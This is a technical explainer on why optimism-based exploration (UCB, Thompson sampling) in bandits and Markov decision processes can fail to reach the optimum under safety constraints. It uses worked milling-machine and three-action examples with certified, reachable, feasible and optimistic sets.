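# Why optimism-based exploration can fail under constraints: when the feasible set never grows to contain the optimal policy

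## Optimism, and why it works without constraints

Optimism-based exploration is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own choices. The program, or learner, does not know what effects its actions will have. At each step, it acts on the most favourable model of the world that is consistent with its data. These methods have strong mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees assume that the learner may try any action, which many real tasks forbid. A robot must not hit people and a power grid must stay within its operating limits, yet nobody can tell the learner in advance exactly which actions would break these rules. The learner can then use only the actions it has evidence are safe, and the best action may not be among them.

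For example, an operator runs a milling machine in batches, picks a cutting speed for each batch and wants as much good output as possible. Faster cutting makes the motor hotter, and the motor must stay below 80 degrees. The operator does not know how speed affects output or temperature.

### Bandits and regret

Take the temperature limit away and the operator faces a multi-armed bandit problem (the name comes from a row of slot machines with unknown payouts). There are $A$ actions, here the speeds, and $T$ rounds, here the batches. Each action $a$ has a mean reward $f(a)$ between 0 and 1, which stays the same throughout and which the learner does not know. In round $t$ the learner picks an action $a_t$ and sees a noisy reward for that action only. It finds out nothing about what the other speeds would have produced. Its score is the regret, the reward it loses against someone who knew the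 best action $a^*$ and played it every time:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f(a^*)-f(a_t)\bigr).$$

A learner that settles on a suboptimal action loses the same amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per round goes to zero.

The obvious method, playing the action with the best average reward so far, can settle permanently on the wrong action. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 is better, giving a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The learner tries each once. With probability 1/4, action 2 gives 0 on its trial, and the greedy learner never plays it again because action 1's average is always 1/2. It then loses 1/4 per round on average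 compared with playing action 2. If the learner could see both rewards in every round, later draws would soon correct the low estimate, but it sees only the reward of the action it plays.

### Confidence intervals and the UCB rule

The remedy is to keep track of how little one knows. Suppose the learner has tried an action $n$ times and its average reward is $\hat f$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from the true mean, gives the confidence interval

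$$\hat f \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2T^2A/\delta)}{n}},$$

and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true means of all actions lie inside their intervals in every round at once. The half-width, or radius, shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$: four times as many trials halve it.

Let $U_t(a)$ and $L_t(a)$ be the upper and lower ends of the interval for action $a$ in round $t$. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule plays the action with the largest $U_t(a)$. An action can have a high upper end because its average is good or because it has had few trials, so choosing by this number combines pursuing reward with exploring. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the general principle as collecting the environments that are plausible given the data, then picking the most favourable one. The best-known version of the rule, UCB1, comes from a 2002 paper by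 Auer and colleagues, and *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) traces it to an upper-confidence approach that Lai and Robbins published in 1985.

### The regret proof

The standard proof, here as Foster and Rakhlin set it out, has two steps. Suppose all the intervals are valid. The true value of the best action then lies below the upper end of its own interval, and that upper end cannot exceed the upper end of the action the learner actually chose, because the learner chose the largest:

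$$f(a^*)\;\le\;U_t(a^*)\;\le\;U_t(a_t).$$

The true value of the chosen action is at least $L_t(a_t)$. Subtracting gives

$$f(a^*)-f(a_t)\;\le\;U_t(a_t)-L_t(a_t).$$

So the loss in any round is at most the width of the interval of the action played in that round.

The second step shows that these widths cannot stay large. Each play of an action raises its count $n$ by one and narrows its interval. Since there are only $A$ actions, the learner can play actions with wide intervals in only a limited number of rounds. Summing $1/\sqrt n$ over $n$ plays of one action gives roughly $2\sqrt n$. The total over all actions is largest when the $T$ rounds are spread evenly, and it is then of order $\sqrt{AT}$. Including the logarithm from the radius, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{AT\log(AT/\delta)}$. No algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{AT}$ on every problem, so only the logarithm could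 be improved.

The bound depends only on the interval width at the action played, so the learner doesn't need to know every action well. A poor speed's interval can stay wide for the whole run, provided its upper end stays below that of the speed being played.

### Two speeds, with numbers

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, uses a slightly simpler radius for UCB, $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$, which is convenient for working an example by hand. Let the run last 10,000 batches, so that the radius is $4.29/\sqrt n$. The slow speed has a true mean of 0.5 and the fast speed 0.7. After 25 batches at each, luck has put them the wrong way round: the slow speed averages 0.72 and the fast one 0.64. Both radii are 0.86. The upper ends are 1.58 and 1.50, and the rule picks the slow speed. (An upper end above 1, for a reward that cannot exceed 1, only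 means that the data are still thin.)

Each further slow batch brings in about 0.5. After four of them, the slow speed's average has fallen to 0.69 and its radius to 0.80. This puts its upper end at 1.49, just below the fast speed's unchanged 1.50, so the learner switches. The learner tries the slow speed because it overestimates that speed's value, and those trials correct the overestimate.

The same reasoning limits the total loss over the run. While the intervals are valid, the upper end of the fast speed's interval is at least 0.7, and the upper end of the slow speed's interval is at most 0.5 plus twice its radius. The rule can therefore pick the slow speed only while that radius is at least 0.1, which covers about 1,840 batches. At 0.2 per batch, the loss is at most about 370, compared with 2,000 for an operator who stays on the slow speed throughout.

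Krishnamurthy's theorem generalizes this count. If an action falls short of the best by a gap $\Delta$, the learner plays it on the order of $\log T/\Delta^2$ times, which adds regret of order $\log T/\Delta$. The same argument applies to several optimistic rules, as long as there are finitely many actions and repeated trials shrink the radius.

UCB also corrects the greedy learner's mistake of underrating a good action. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, with the same radius, action 2 has an upper end of 4.29 after its unlucky first draw. UCB plays action 1 next because its upper end is higher, at 4.79. That play lowers action 1's upper end to 3.53, so UCB then tries action 2 a second time.

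### Thompson sampling and Gaussian processes

Thompson sampling achieves a similar result using random sampling instead of confidence bounds. The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it with each reward. In every round it draws one model at random from the updated distribution and plays the action that is best under that model. So it plays each action with the probability that the action is best, given the data. Foster and Rakhlin prove that its regret, averaged over the prior, is at most $\sqrt{AT\log A}$.

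Separate intervals for separate actions waste information when the actions are similar. A speed dial, for example, may have hundreds of positions, and neighbouring positions give similar output. A common way to use that similarity is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. One chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two points are related. Data at a few speeds then yield a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$ at every speed, with $\sigma$ small near the speeds already tried and large far from them. The confidence interval is $\mu(a)\pm\beta\,\sigma(a)$, and the optimistic rule plays the speed with the highest upper end. The factor $\beta$ has to be large enough for the intervals to contain the true values at all speeds at once. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) relies on a result that such a $\beta$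 exists if the unknown function is regular enough, meaning that its norm in the kernel's function space is at most a known number $B$. This is an assumption that the data do not establish. If it is wrong, the intervals can be wrong too, which is a greater worry when they are used to guarantee a safe motor temperature than when they are only used to rank outputs.

### From single choices to policies

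A fast batch leaves the motor hot for the next one, so batches are not independent. The usual model for this dependence is the episodic Markov decision process. An episode, say one shift, has $H$ steps. At each step the system is in some state (motor temperature, tool wear), the learner takes an action and collects a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. The learner picks a policy for each episode and observes the whole episode before picking the next. The value of a policy is its expected total reward per episode, and regret is now the sum over episodes of the gap in value between the best policy and the chosen one.

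Exploration matters more in multi-step problems than in bandits. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock", a chain of $H$ steps that gives a reward only if the learner picks the correct one of two actions at every step. A learner that acts at random reaches the reward with probability $2^{-H}$, which is about one in a million for 20 steps.

UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration) uses optimism to explore when the transition probabilities are unknown. The learner counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and estimates the transition probabilities from these counts. It adds a bonus to the reward for each state and action that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of times it has tried that action in that state. It then plans backwards from the last step as if the estimates and the inflated rewards were true, and runs the resulting policy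 for one episode. The bonuses make rarely visited states look attractive, so the learner plans to visit them.

The two steps of the bandit proof carry over. The bonuses make the optimistic value at least as high as the true value of the best policy, and the loss in each episode is at most the sum of the uncertainties along the path the learner's own policy takes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and total reward per episode of at most 1, Foster and Rakhlin derive regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

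These results cover small sets of actions, linear models and small state spaces. Foster and Rakhlin also show that optimism can fail for more general classes of reward functions even without constraints, so not every failure of optimism is due to constraints.

### Adding a limit

Now the motor temperature comes back. A constrained Markov decision process has a second quantity besides reward, a cost, and a limit $\xi$ on it. In the most common form, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the task is

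$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le\xi,$$

where $V_r$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over an episode and $V_c$ its expected total cost. The policies that satisfy the condition under the true model form the feasible set, and the optimal policy is the best of those. Which policies they are depends on facts that the learner lacks. In the version that As and colleagues study, the learner knows the reward and cost functions but not the dynamics: the operator knows that 85 degrees is too hot, but not which sequence of speeds leads there.

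Wachi and colleagues count seven common ways of writing the constraint. For exploration, what matters most is the span over which the limit applies.

| The limit applies to | Condition | For the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, with certainty | The cost is at most $\xi$ with probability 1 at each step | No batch ever exceeds 80 degrees |
| Every step, in expectation | The expected cost at each step is at most that step's limit | The expected temperature of each batch is within the limit, though an unlucky batch may run hot |
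| Each episode, in expectation | The expected total cost per episode is at most $\xi$ | At most one hot batch per shift, on average over chance |
| The run as a whole | Total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes | Early shifts may run hot, and the average excess must fade |

A limit on the expected number of hot batches implies the same limit on the probability of any hot batch, because that probability never exceeds the expected number. But a limit on the probability does not imply the same limit on the expected number. For example, a policy that overheats the motor in all 100 batches of one shift in a hundred, and in no batches of the other shifts, has a 1 per cent chance of any hot batch in a shift but an expected count of one per shift. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about its own pair of constraints, where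 the cumulative constraint can guarantee the probabilistic one but the two are not equivalent.

It also matters whether the constraint applies during learning or only to the final policy. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) allows violations during learning as long as their total grows slowly. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires constraints to hold with probability 1 even during training. In some problems between these two, what the learner may do next depends on its cumulative record. In bandits with a global budget, the learner has a fixed stock of some resource for the whole run, and in "conservative" bandits, its cumulative reward must stay above a fixed share of what a baseline strategy would have earned. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) distinguish their problem from both, because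 its limit applies to each round separately, regardless of how the learner did in earlier rounds.

### The premise about availability

The proof for UCB used the chain $f(a^*)\le U_t(a^*)\le U_t(a_t)$. The first inequality requires valid confidence intervals. The second holds because the learner picks the action with the highest upper bound from a set that includes the best action, $a^*$. Without constraints, the set always includes $a^*$ because every action is available.

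The width of the chosen action's interval may no longer bound the loss when a constraint must hold in every round. Suppose the machine has a third speed, with a true mean of 0.9 and a safe motor temperature, but the operator cannot yet rule out that it overheats the motor. The operator may then choose only between the speeds worth 0.5 and 0.7. UCB settles on the second, and the width of its interval shrinks towards zero while the loss stays at 0.2 per batch. The third speed's interval still has a high upper end, as the unlucky action's did in the greedy example, but this does not lead UCB to try it because the operator may not play it. Thompson sampling has the same problem, since it cannot play an action with the probability that the action is best if it may not play the action at all.

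Optimism can still work when some actions are unavailable. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) mentions "sleeping" and "mortal" bandits, in which actions become unavailable temporarily or permanently, and reports that versions of UCB1 work well for both. In the sleeping case, the learner is usually compared with the best action available in that round, so it isn't penalized for missing actions it could not have played. Under a safety constraint, the learner is compared with the best feasible action, even if it isn't allowed to play that action. It can add an action to its allowed set only when its own data show that the action is safe.

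Amani and colleagues identify this gap in the linear case. The certified set contains only the actions that are safe under every model still consistent with the data. It may not contain the best action, so the step that holds automatically in the unconstrained proof can fail. As and colleagues make the same point about policies, and add that optimism and Thompson sampling do not address the need to enlarge the certified set because they are aimed at reward. They support this second claim by citing earlier work, without proving it.

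## What "feasible set" can mean while learning

The feasible set depends only on the true model, so it never grows. Learning expands the certified set, which is the part of the feasible set that the data have shown to be safe. Papers on safe exploration use "safe set" for both, and also for the set of actions that might still turn out to be safe. Whether optimism causes the learner to miss the optimum depends on which of these sets excludes it.

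### Truth, certainty and possibility

Let $c(a)$ be the true expected cost of action $a$ and $\xi$ the limit, which applies in every round. Let $\mathcal C_t$ be the collection of cost functions that are still consistent with the data after $t$ rounds. The feasible set $F$, the certified set $S_t$ and the optimistic set $O_t$ are then

$$F=\{a: c(a)\le\xi\},$$

$$S_t=\{a:\tilde c(a)\le\xi\ \text{ for every }\tilde c\in\mathcal C_t\},$$

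$$O_t=\{a:\tilde c(a)\le\xi\ \text{ for some }\tilde c\in\mathcal C_t\}.$$

The sets satisfy $S_t\subseteq F\subseteq O_t$ as long as the true cost function is in $\mathcal C_t$, because an action safe under every plausible function is safe under the true one, and an action safe under the true one is safe under at least one plausible function.

The same definitions work for policies. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) study systems, such as drones, whose dynamics the learner does not know. They count a policy as truly safe if, whatever the noise, it keeps the system within its limits for a fixed number of steps and ends in a region already known to be safe. The second condition is needed because an action can be harmless in itself and still lead to a state with no safe way out. Their pessimistic set contains the policies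 that meet both conditions under every plausible model of the dynamics. Their optimistic set contains the policies that meet them under at least one plausible model, while keeping a small margin from the limits.

### What the learner could ever certify

The certified set contains the actions currently known to be safe. Predicting how far it could grow requires an assumption that relates the constraint values of actions the learner has tried to those of actions it has not. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the function behind the constraint changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between actions (Lipschitz continuity). It also assumes a safe seed $S_0$, since otherwise the learner's first action might violate the constraint. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, divides its rounds between seeking reward and enlarging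 the certified set.

In their problem the reward itself must stay above a threshold. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separate the constraint from the reward. For a cost that must stay below a limit, one step of certification from a set $S$ gives

$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\{a:\ c(a')+\varepsilon+L\,d(a,a')\le\xi\ \text{ for some }a'\in S\},$$

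where $d$ is the distance between two actions. Suppose the learner has measured the cost of $a'$ to within $\varepsilon$. At worst it believes that cost to be $c(a')+\varepsilon$, and moving from $a'$ to $a$ adds at most $L\,d(a,a')$. If the total is within the limit, $a$ is safe. The newly certified actions then serve as starting points for the next step, and so on until nothing new joins. The result is the reachable set, $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The accuracy $\varepsilon$ is there because measurements are noisy, so finite data never give a cost exactly.

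*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) avoids the constant $L$, which is hard to choose in practice. In its version, one step adds every action that all valid Gaussian-process models would certify once their uncertainty on the current set is at most $\varepsilon$.

### The four sets on a milling machine

Suppose the milling machine has eight speeds. The operator knows that speed 1 is safe and that the expected motor temperature differs by at most 6 degrees between neighbouring speeds. According to the maker's data sheet, speed 8 heats the motor to at least 85 degrees, which is above the limit of 80. So far the operator has run only speed 1 and has narrowed its temperature to between 57 and 63 degrees. Vibration at speeds 3 and 4 spoils part of the output.

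| Speed | Output | True temperature | Lowest plausible | Highest plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 60 | 57 | 63 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 64 | 51 | 69 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 68 | 55 | 75 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 72 | 61 | 81 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 75 | 67 | 87 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 79 | 73 | 93 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 83 | 79 | 99 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 86 | 85 | 105 |

The certified set contains the speeds whose highest plausible temperature is at most 80, and the optimistic set contains those whose lowest plausible temperature is at most 80. The reachable set here assumes that temperatures are measured to within 1 degree. Measuring at speed 1 certifies everything up to speed 4, since 60 + 1 + 18 = 79. Measuring at speed 4 then certifies speed 5, since 72 + 1 + 6 = 79. No further speeds can be certified, so the reachable set ends at speed 5.

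| Set | Speeds | Why the next speed is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 1 to 3 | Speed 4 might run at 81 degrees |
| Reachable | 1 to 5 | With speed 5 measured to within 1 degree, speed 6 might still run at 82 |
| Feasible | 1 to 6 | Speed 7 runs at 83 |
| Optimistic | 1 to 7 | Speed 8 runs at 85 or more |

Only the data sheet keeps speed 8 out of the optimistic set. The operator's measurements cannot rule it out, because they all come from speeds that keep the temperature at or below 80 degrees, and a temperature curve that levels off at 80 fits them as well as the true one. Under this kind of assumption, safe data cannot shrink the optimistic set, although it can enlarge the certified set.

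### How the sets nest over time

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, work out how the certified set relates to the reachable one. Their guarantees hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, namely whenever the confidence intervals contain the true costs in all rounds. In every round,

$$S_0\subseteq S_t\subseteq\bar R_0(S_0)\subseteq F\subseteq O_t,$$

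where $\bar R_0(S_0)$ is the reachable set for a learner with perfect measurements. The second inclusion holds because the true cost of an action is never above its upper bound. If the upper bound at $a'$ is low enough to certify $a$, the true cost at $a'$ is low enough too.

The certified set also has a lower bound. If the learner explores systematically, the set contains all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ by some round $t^*$, which grows with the size of the reachable set and roughly with $1/\varepsilon^2$. On the milling machine, an accuracy of 3 degrees gives a reachable set of speeds 1 to 4. An operator who explores to that accuracy is sure to certify speed 4, may or may not certify speed 5, and will never certify speed 6.

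The proof rests on a fact that Berkenkamp and colleagues state explicitly. If part of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ is still missing from the certified set, then at least one missing action can be certified in a single step. Otherwise another step would add nothing, so the certified set would already be closed under certification and would contain the whole reachable set. Therefore, until the certified set covers the reachable set, it always contains an action whose cost, measured to within $\varepsilon$, would allow another action to be certified.

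Despite its name, the "optimistic safe set" of Turchetta and colleagues differs from $O_t$. It contains the actions that the learner might still be able to certify by working outwards from the current certified set with a margin of $\varepsilon$. With enough exploration it ends up inside the certified set, whereas $O_t$ always contains the certified set.

The statement that the certified set "never contains the optimum" can now describe three situations, and they call for different verdicts on optimism.

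### The optimum lies on the limit

Every action $a$ that joins the reachable set has a slack of at least $\varepsilon$, because joining requires $c(a')+L\,d(a,a')$ to be at most $\xi-\varepsilon$, and $c(a)$ cannot exceed that sum. Berkenkamp and colleagues accordingly treat learning to accuracy $\varepsilon$ as equivalent to requiring a slack of at least $\varepsilon$. An optimum whose cost equals the limit therefore stays outside the reachable set for every positive $\varepsilon$, unless it was in the seed. No finite amount of noisy data can certify it. If the true temperature is exactly at the 80-degree limit, a valid upper bound on it stays above 80 as long as any uncertainty remains.

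This is often harmless. Suppose the machine has a continuous dial instead of eight fixed speeds, the temperature rises from 60 degrees at setting 1 by 4 degrees per notch, and output rises by 0.1 per notch. The best setting is 6, which runs at exactly 80 degrees. With an accuracy of 1 degree and the same bound of 6 degrees per notch, the first step certifies settings up to 4.17, which runs at 72.7 degrees. The next two steps reach 76.9 and 78.3 degrees. Each step cuts the gap to 79 degrees by two-thirds, so the certified settings approach 5.75, where output is 0.025 below the optimum. With an accuracy of 0.1 degrees, the shortfall is 0.0025. The certified set never contains the optimum, but with enough accuracy its best value comes as close as the operator likes, though the operator incurs some regret along the way.

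The argument holds only if the dial is continuous. If speed 6 on the eight-speed machine ran at exactly 80 degrees, the next best choice would be speed 5, and no amount of data would shrink the difference between the two.

### The optimum is out of reach

On the eight-speed machine, the best feasible speed is 6, with an output of 0.95. At that speed the machine runs at 79 degrees, which is within the limit, but a safe operator can never find this out. A second machine could have the same temperatures at speeds 1 to 5 but run at 81 degrees at speed 6, which is over the limit. The operator's assumptions allow this 6-degree rise from speed 5. Every measurement the operator could safely take looks the same on both machines, so an operator who must be safe on the second has to refuse speed 6 on both.

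This holds for any exploration rule. Sui and colleagues note that no algorithm that learns the function only to within $\varepsilon$ can certify anything outside $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$, and they compare their algorithm with the best reachable action instead of the best feasible one. Even a perfect safe learner falls short of speed 6 by 0.05 per batch forever, so its regret against that speed grows in proportion to the number of batches, while its regret against speed 5 can grow much more slowly.

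Whether an action is "out of reach" depends on what the learner may assume. If the operator knew that neighbouring speeds differ by at most 4 degrees, which is true of this machine, they could certify speed 6 from speed 5, since 75 + 1 + 4 = 80. Sui and colleagues also describe a variant of SafeOpt that certifies an action directly from its Gaussian-process interval, which can certify actions that the Lipschitz bound alone would not.

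Sometimes a stretch of unsafe actions separates the optimum from the seed. Prajapat and colleagues point out that a learner that runs only safe policies cannot discover safe policies disconnected in this way. Their guarantee covers only policies connected to the pessimistic set by a continuous path of safe policies.

### The exploration rule stalls

Speed 5, by contrast, is reachable, but the operator may still never certify it. Suppose the operator already knows the output at every speed, so optimism about reward means running the certified speed with the highest output, which is speed 2 at 0.7. Repeated runs establish that its temperature is 64 degrees, which is enough to certify speed 4 but not speed 5, because 64 + 18 = 82 is above the limit even with a perfect measurement. To certify speed 5, the operator would need to measure speed 4, but speed 4 yields only 0.4, so the operator never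 runs it. The certified set stays at speeds 1 to 4, and the operator loses 0.2 per batch compared with running speed 5.

A different rule would avoid this loss without risk by running speed 4 to measure its temperature. If twenty batches were enough to measure it to within 2 degrees, they would produce 20 × 0.3 = 6 fewer units of output than twenty batches at speed 2. Speed 5 would make up the difference in thirty batches. The comparison is less clear when the outputs are unknown, because an optimistic operator tries speed 4 a few times to learn its output, and those batches also measure its temperature.

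Sui and colleagues observed the effect in simulations comparing SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which plays the certified action with the highest upper confidence bound on reward. Safe-UCB did worse on average over 100 rounds, across 100 functions drawn from a Gaussian process with 100 safe seeds for each. Sui and colleagues trace this to cases where Safe-UCB neglected low-reward actions at the edge of the certified set and got stuck at a local optimum. They measured regret against the best reachable action, so an unreachable optimum cannot explain the difference. The gap was much smaller in their two applications, film recommendation and choosing spinal stimulation patterns (with data from injured rats), where both methods explored much of the reachable set.

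Bottero and colleagues found a similar weakness in a non-optimistic rule that is also based only on reward. It picks the certified action most informative about the highest attainable reward. This rule did about as well as SafeOpt when one random function served as both reward and constraint, but very poorly when they drew the two functions independently. With a shared function, the edge of the certified set often looked promising for reward, so the rule enlarged the set as a side effect.

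Neither experiment shows that the certified set had stopped growing for good, because slow growth can look the same over 100 rounds. Even under SafeOpt, the certified set often stays unchanged for several rounds while evidence accumulates.

### Arms that share no information

Suppose the eight speeds are instead eight separate machines whose motor temperatures are unrelated. The operator knows that machines 1 and 2 are safe but knows nothing about the rest. Running machine 1 a million times would determine its temperature to a fraction of a degree, but the data would still fit a temperature of either 70 or 90 degrees for machine 3. The operator cannot certify machine 3, so may not run it and never gets data on it. The certified set and the reachable set both equal the seed in every round.

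Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions about the function. Turchetta and colleagues explain that without some regularity in the constraint, a learner cannot infer that a decision is safe before trying it. If machine 3 is the best of the eight, UCB, Thompson sampling, random choice and SafeOpt all miss it. UCB keeps its usual guarantee relative to the better of the two machines it may use, and no safe learner could do much better.

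So an example with unrelated arms is not evidence against optimism, even though the certified set never contains the optimum. An example shows a fault in optimism only if some certified action, like speed 4 on the milling machine, provides information about the uncertified optimal action, and optimism gives no reason to play it.

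## The argument that optimism stalls

On the milling machine, speed 4 gives poor output but useful temperature readings, and an operator who considers only output never runs it. Several papers on safe exploration generalize this kind of case into an argument against optimism under constraints. The argument has four premises:

1. In every round, the learner may play only actions from the certified set.
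2. The best feasible action may lie outside that set at the start.
3. The set grows only when new data tighten the learner's estimates of the constraint.
4. Plain optimism picks actions for the reward they might bring, so it may avoid the actions whose data would tighten those estimates.

If all four premises hold, the learner may keep playing the best certified action while a better one stays outside the certified set. A guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds must cover every problem in its class, so a single problem on which plain optimism stalls refutes it. The premises do not establish how often stalls happen.

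### What each premise rests on

Premise 1 is a decision about the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) explains that a learner may earn low reward while it learns, but must satisfy the safety constraint in every episode. A designer who tolerates some violations during learning rejects this premise, so the argument no longer applies.

Premise 2 comes from pessimism. Wendl and colleagues point out that the optimal policy may be one of the safe policies that violate the constraints under the worst plausible model. They also assume that the optimal policy has some slack, however little, which rules out an optimum exactly on the limit.

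Premise 3 follows from how learners build the certified set. In the version that As and colleagues use, a policy $\pi$ joins the set if it is close enough to a policy $\pi'$ that is already in it:

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le\xi.$$

Here $P_n(\pi')$ is the highest expected cost of $\pi'$ under any model still plausible after $n$ episodes, and $\xi$ is the limit. The term $D(\pi,\pi')$ bounds how much more $\pi$ could cost than $\pi'$, including both the direct cost of choosing different actions and the effect of the different states those actions may lead to. New data can only remove models from the plausible set, so $P_n(\pi')$ never rises, and as it falls more policies pass the test. Because the test contains no reward term, an episode with high reward but no new information about the dynamics certifies no new policy.

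Reward-seeking data can still be useful. In the problem Sui and colleagues study, one function is both reward and constraint, so every observation of reward is also an observation of safety. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4, which is about where an optimistic learner gets its data.

### The evidence behind the fourth premise

As and colleagues write that optimism and Thompson sampling "do not address this need for safe set expansion". Wendl and colleagues write in a figure caption that ordinary exploration and exploitation "may not find an optimal policy because search is limited" to the policies certified so far, while expansion "proactively enlarges the safe set and reaches the optimum". Both papers propose algorithms that also reward the learner for visiting uncertain states.

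As and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Sui and colleagues for their statement. Sui and colleagues support it only through the simulation with Safe-UCB, and they prove no theorem about that algorithm. Their passage on the failure of naive approaches concerns a version of UCB that ignores the constraint and so picks unsafe actions.

Using one function for both reward and safety also puts optimism at a disadvantage in their simulation. The actions at the edge of the feasible set have the lowest rewards that the constraint permits, so a learner that knows the edge fairly well has little reason to choose those actions for their reward.

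The two rules can behave similarly, as they did in the film test. For one user, both algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*. Safe-UCB recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. The user had rated all these films above the threshold. SafeOpt reached a slightly larger set of films overall, but this brought little benefit because regret fell to zero quickly under every algorithm.

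### How exploration inside the set stops its growth

Bottero and colleagues give the most detailed account of how exploration stalls. They examine max-value entropy search, the rule from their experiments that seeks only information about the highest attainable reward. This rule isn't optimistic, so if it stalls too, the cause is pursuing reward alone, and optimism is one way of doing that.

In one example of this failure, the actions form a line and the certified set is an interval. The best feasible action lies beyond the right end of the interval. To certify it, the learner needs measurements near the right end, but rewards there are so low that the best certified action is almost certainly elsewhere. The left end looks more promising, so a learner following the optimistic rule measures there instead, and the set does not expand far enough to the right to reach the optimum.

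Their other illustration uses a single function as both reward and constraint, so the rule at first expands the safe set as a side effect. After several measurements, the optimum no longer seems likely to be at the edge. The learner then measures in the interior for many rounds, "effectively stopping the expansion of the safe set", although measurements at the edge could still show that more actions are safe.

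Bottero and colleagues say that the halt lasts for many rounds, but they do not claim that it is permanent. They also describe the opposite fault, in a learner that seeks only information about safety. This learner keeps measuring near the edge of the safe set until the set can grow no further. It then reduces the uncertainty there to very low values before it measures the interior, where the best action may be.

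An optimistic learner should behave in a similar way. It tries an uncertain action at the edge because that action has a high upper confidence bound. Once the bound falls below that of a better action, the learner switches to the better action, even if it has not learned enough about the constraint.

### An illustrative example with three actions

The example below is illustrative, with invented numbers. Each action has a cost, which must not exceed 0.5.

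| Action | Reward | True cost | What the learner knows at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Within the limit | A is safe |
| B | 0.2 | Within the limit | B is safe, and each play gives a noisy reading of C's cost |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | C may or may not be safe |

Suppose first that the learner knows all three rewards and the certified set contains A and B. A learner that is optimistic about reward plays A, since its reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.2. Playing A reveals nothing about C, so the learner faces the same choice in the next round and plays A again. Compared with playing C, it loses 0.5 per round, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Thompson sampling also plays A every round, because A has a higher reward than B in every model it could draw.

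Now suppose the learner plays B on purpose. Let each reading of C's cost have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let the confidence half-width after $n$ readings be

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}.$$

This is the radius from the earlier two-speed example, scaled by the noise. For $T=10{,}000$ it equals $2.146/\sqrt n$. If the readings average their true value of 0.3, the learner can certify C once the half-width falls to 0.2, which takes about 115 plays of B. Each play loses 0.8 against C, so the regret reaches about 92 and stops growing when the learner switches to C.

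Bad luck can raise the regret, because the average can be too high by as much as the half-width even when the interval is valid. To be sure of certifying C, the learner then needs a half-width of 0.1, which takes about 460 plays and results in a regret of 368, still far below 5,000.

The learner doesn't know in advance whether playing B will show that C is safe. If C's true cost were 0.6, it would typically take about 460 plays of B to show that C is unsafe, and the learner would have given up 0.3 in reward per play compared with playing A, or 138 in total. If C's cost were exactly 0.5, no number of plays would show whether C is safe. A rule for enlarging the set therefore has to specify when the learner gives up.

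### When the rewards are uncertain too

Knowing the rewards makes the stall look worse than it often is, because an optimistic learner that doesn't know B's reward will play B to find out. Let the rewards also have noise of 0.5 and the same confidence half-width. The learner plays B as long as B's upper bound exceeds A's. After many plays of A, its upper bound is close to 0.5. B's upper bound falls to 0.5 when its half-width is 0.3, which happens after about 51 plays. (In a run of 10,000 rounds the number is nearer 45, because A's own half-width never quite reaches zero.)

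After 51 readings, the half-width for C's cost is also 0.3, so the upper bound on that cost is 0.6. This is above the limit, so the learner cannot certify C. It has no further reason to play B, and the loss is again about 5,000.

If B's reward were 0.35 instead, the learner would need about 205 plays of B to reach the half-width of 0.15 at which it drops B. It would certify C by accident after about 115 of those plays. However, the learner returns to B only when A's shrinking upper bound falls below B's, so the 115th play of B comes after about 1,950 rounds, at a regret of roughly 1,000. A learner that played B on purpose from the start would certify C at a regret of about 75.

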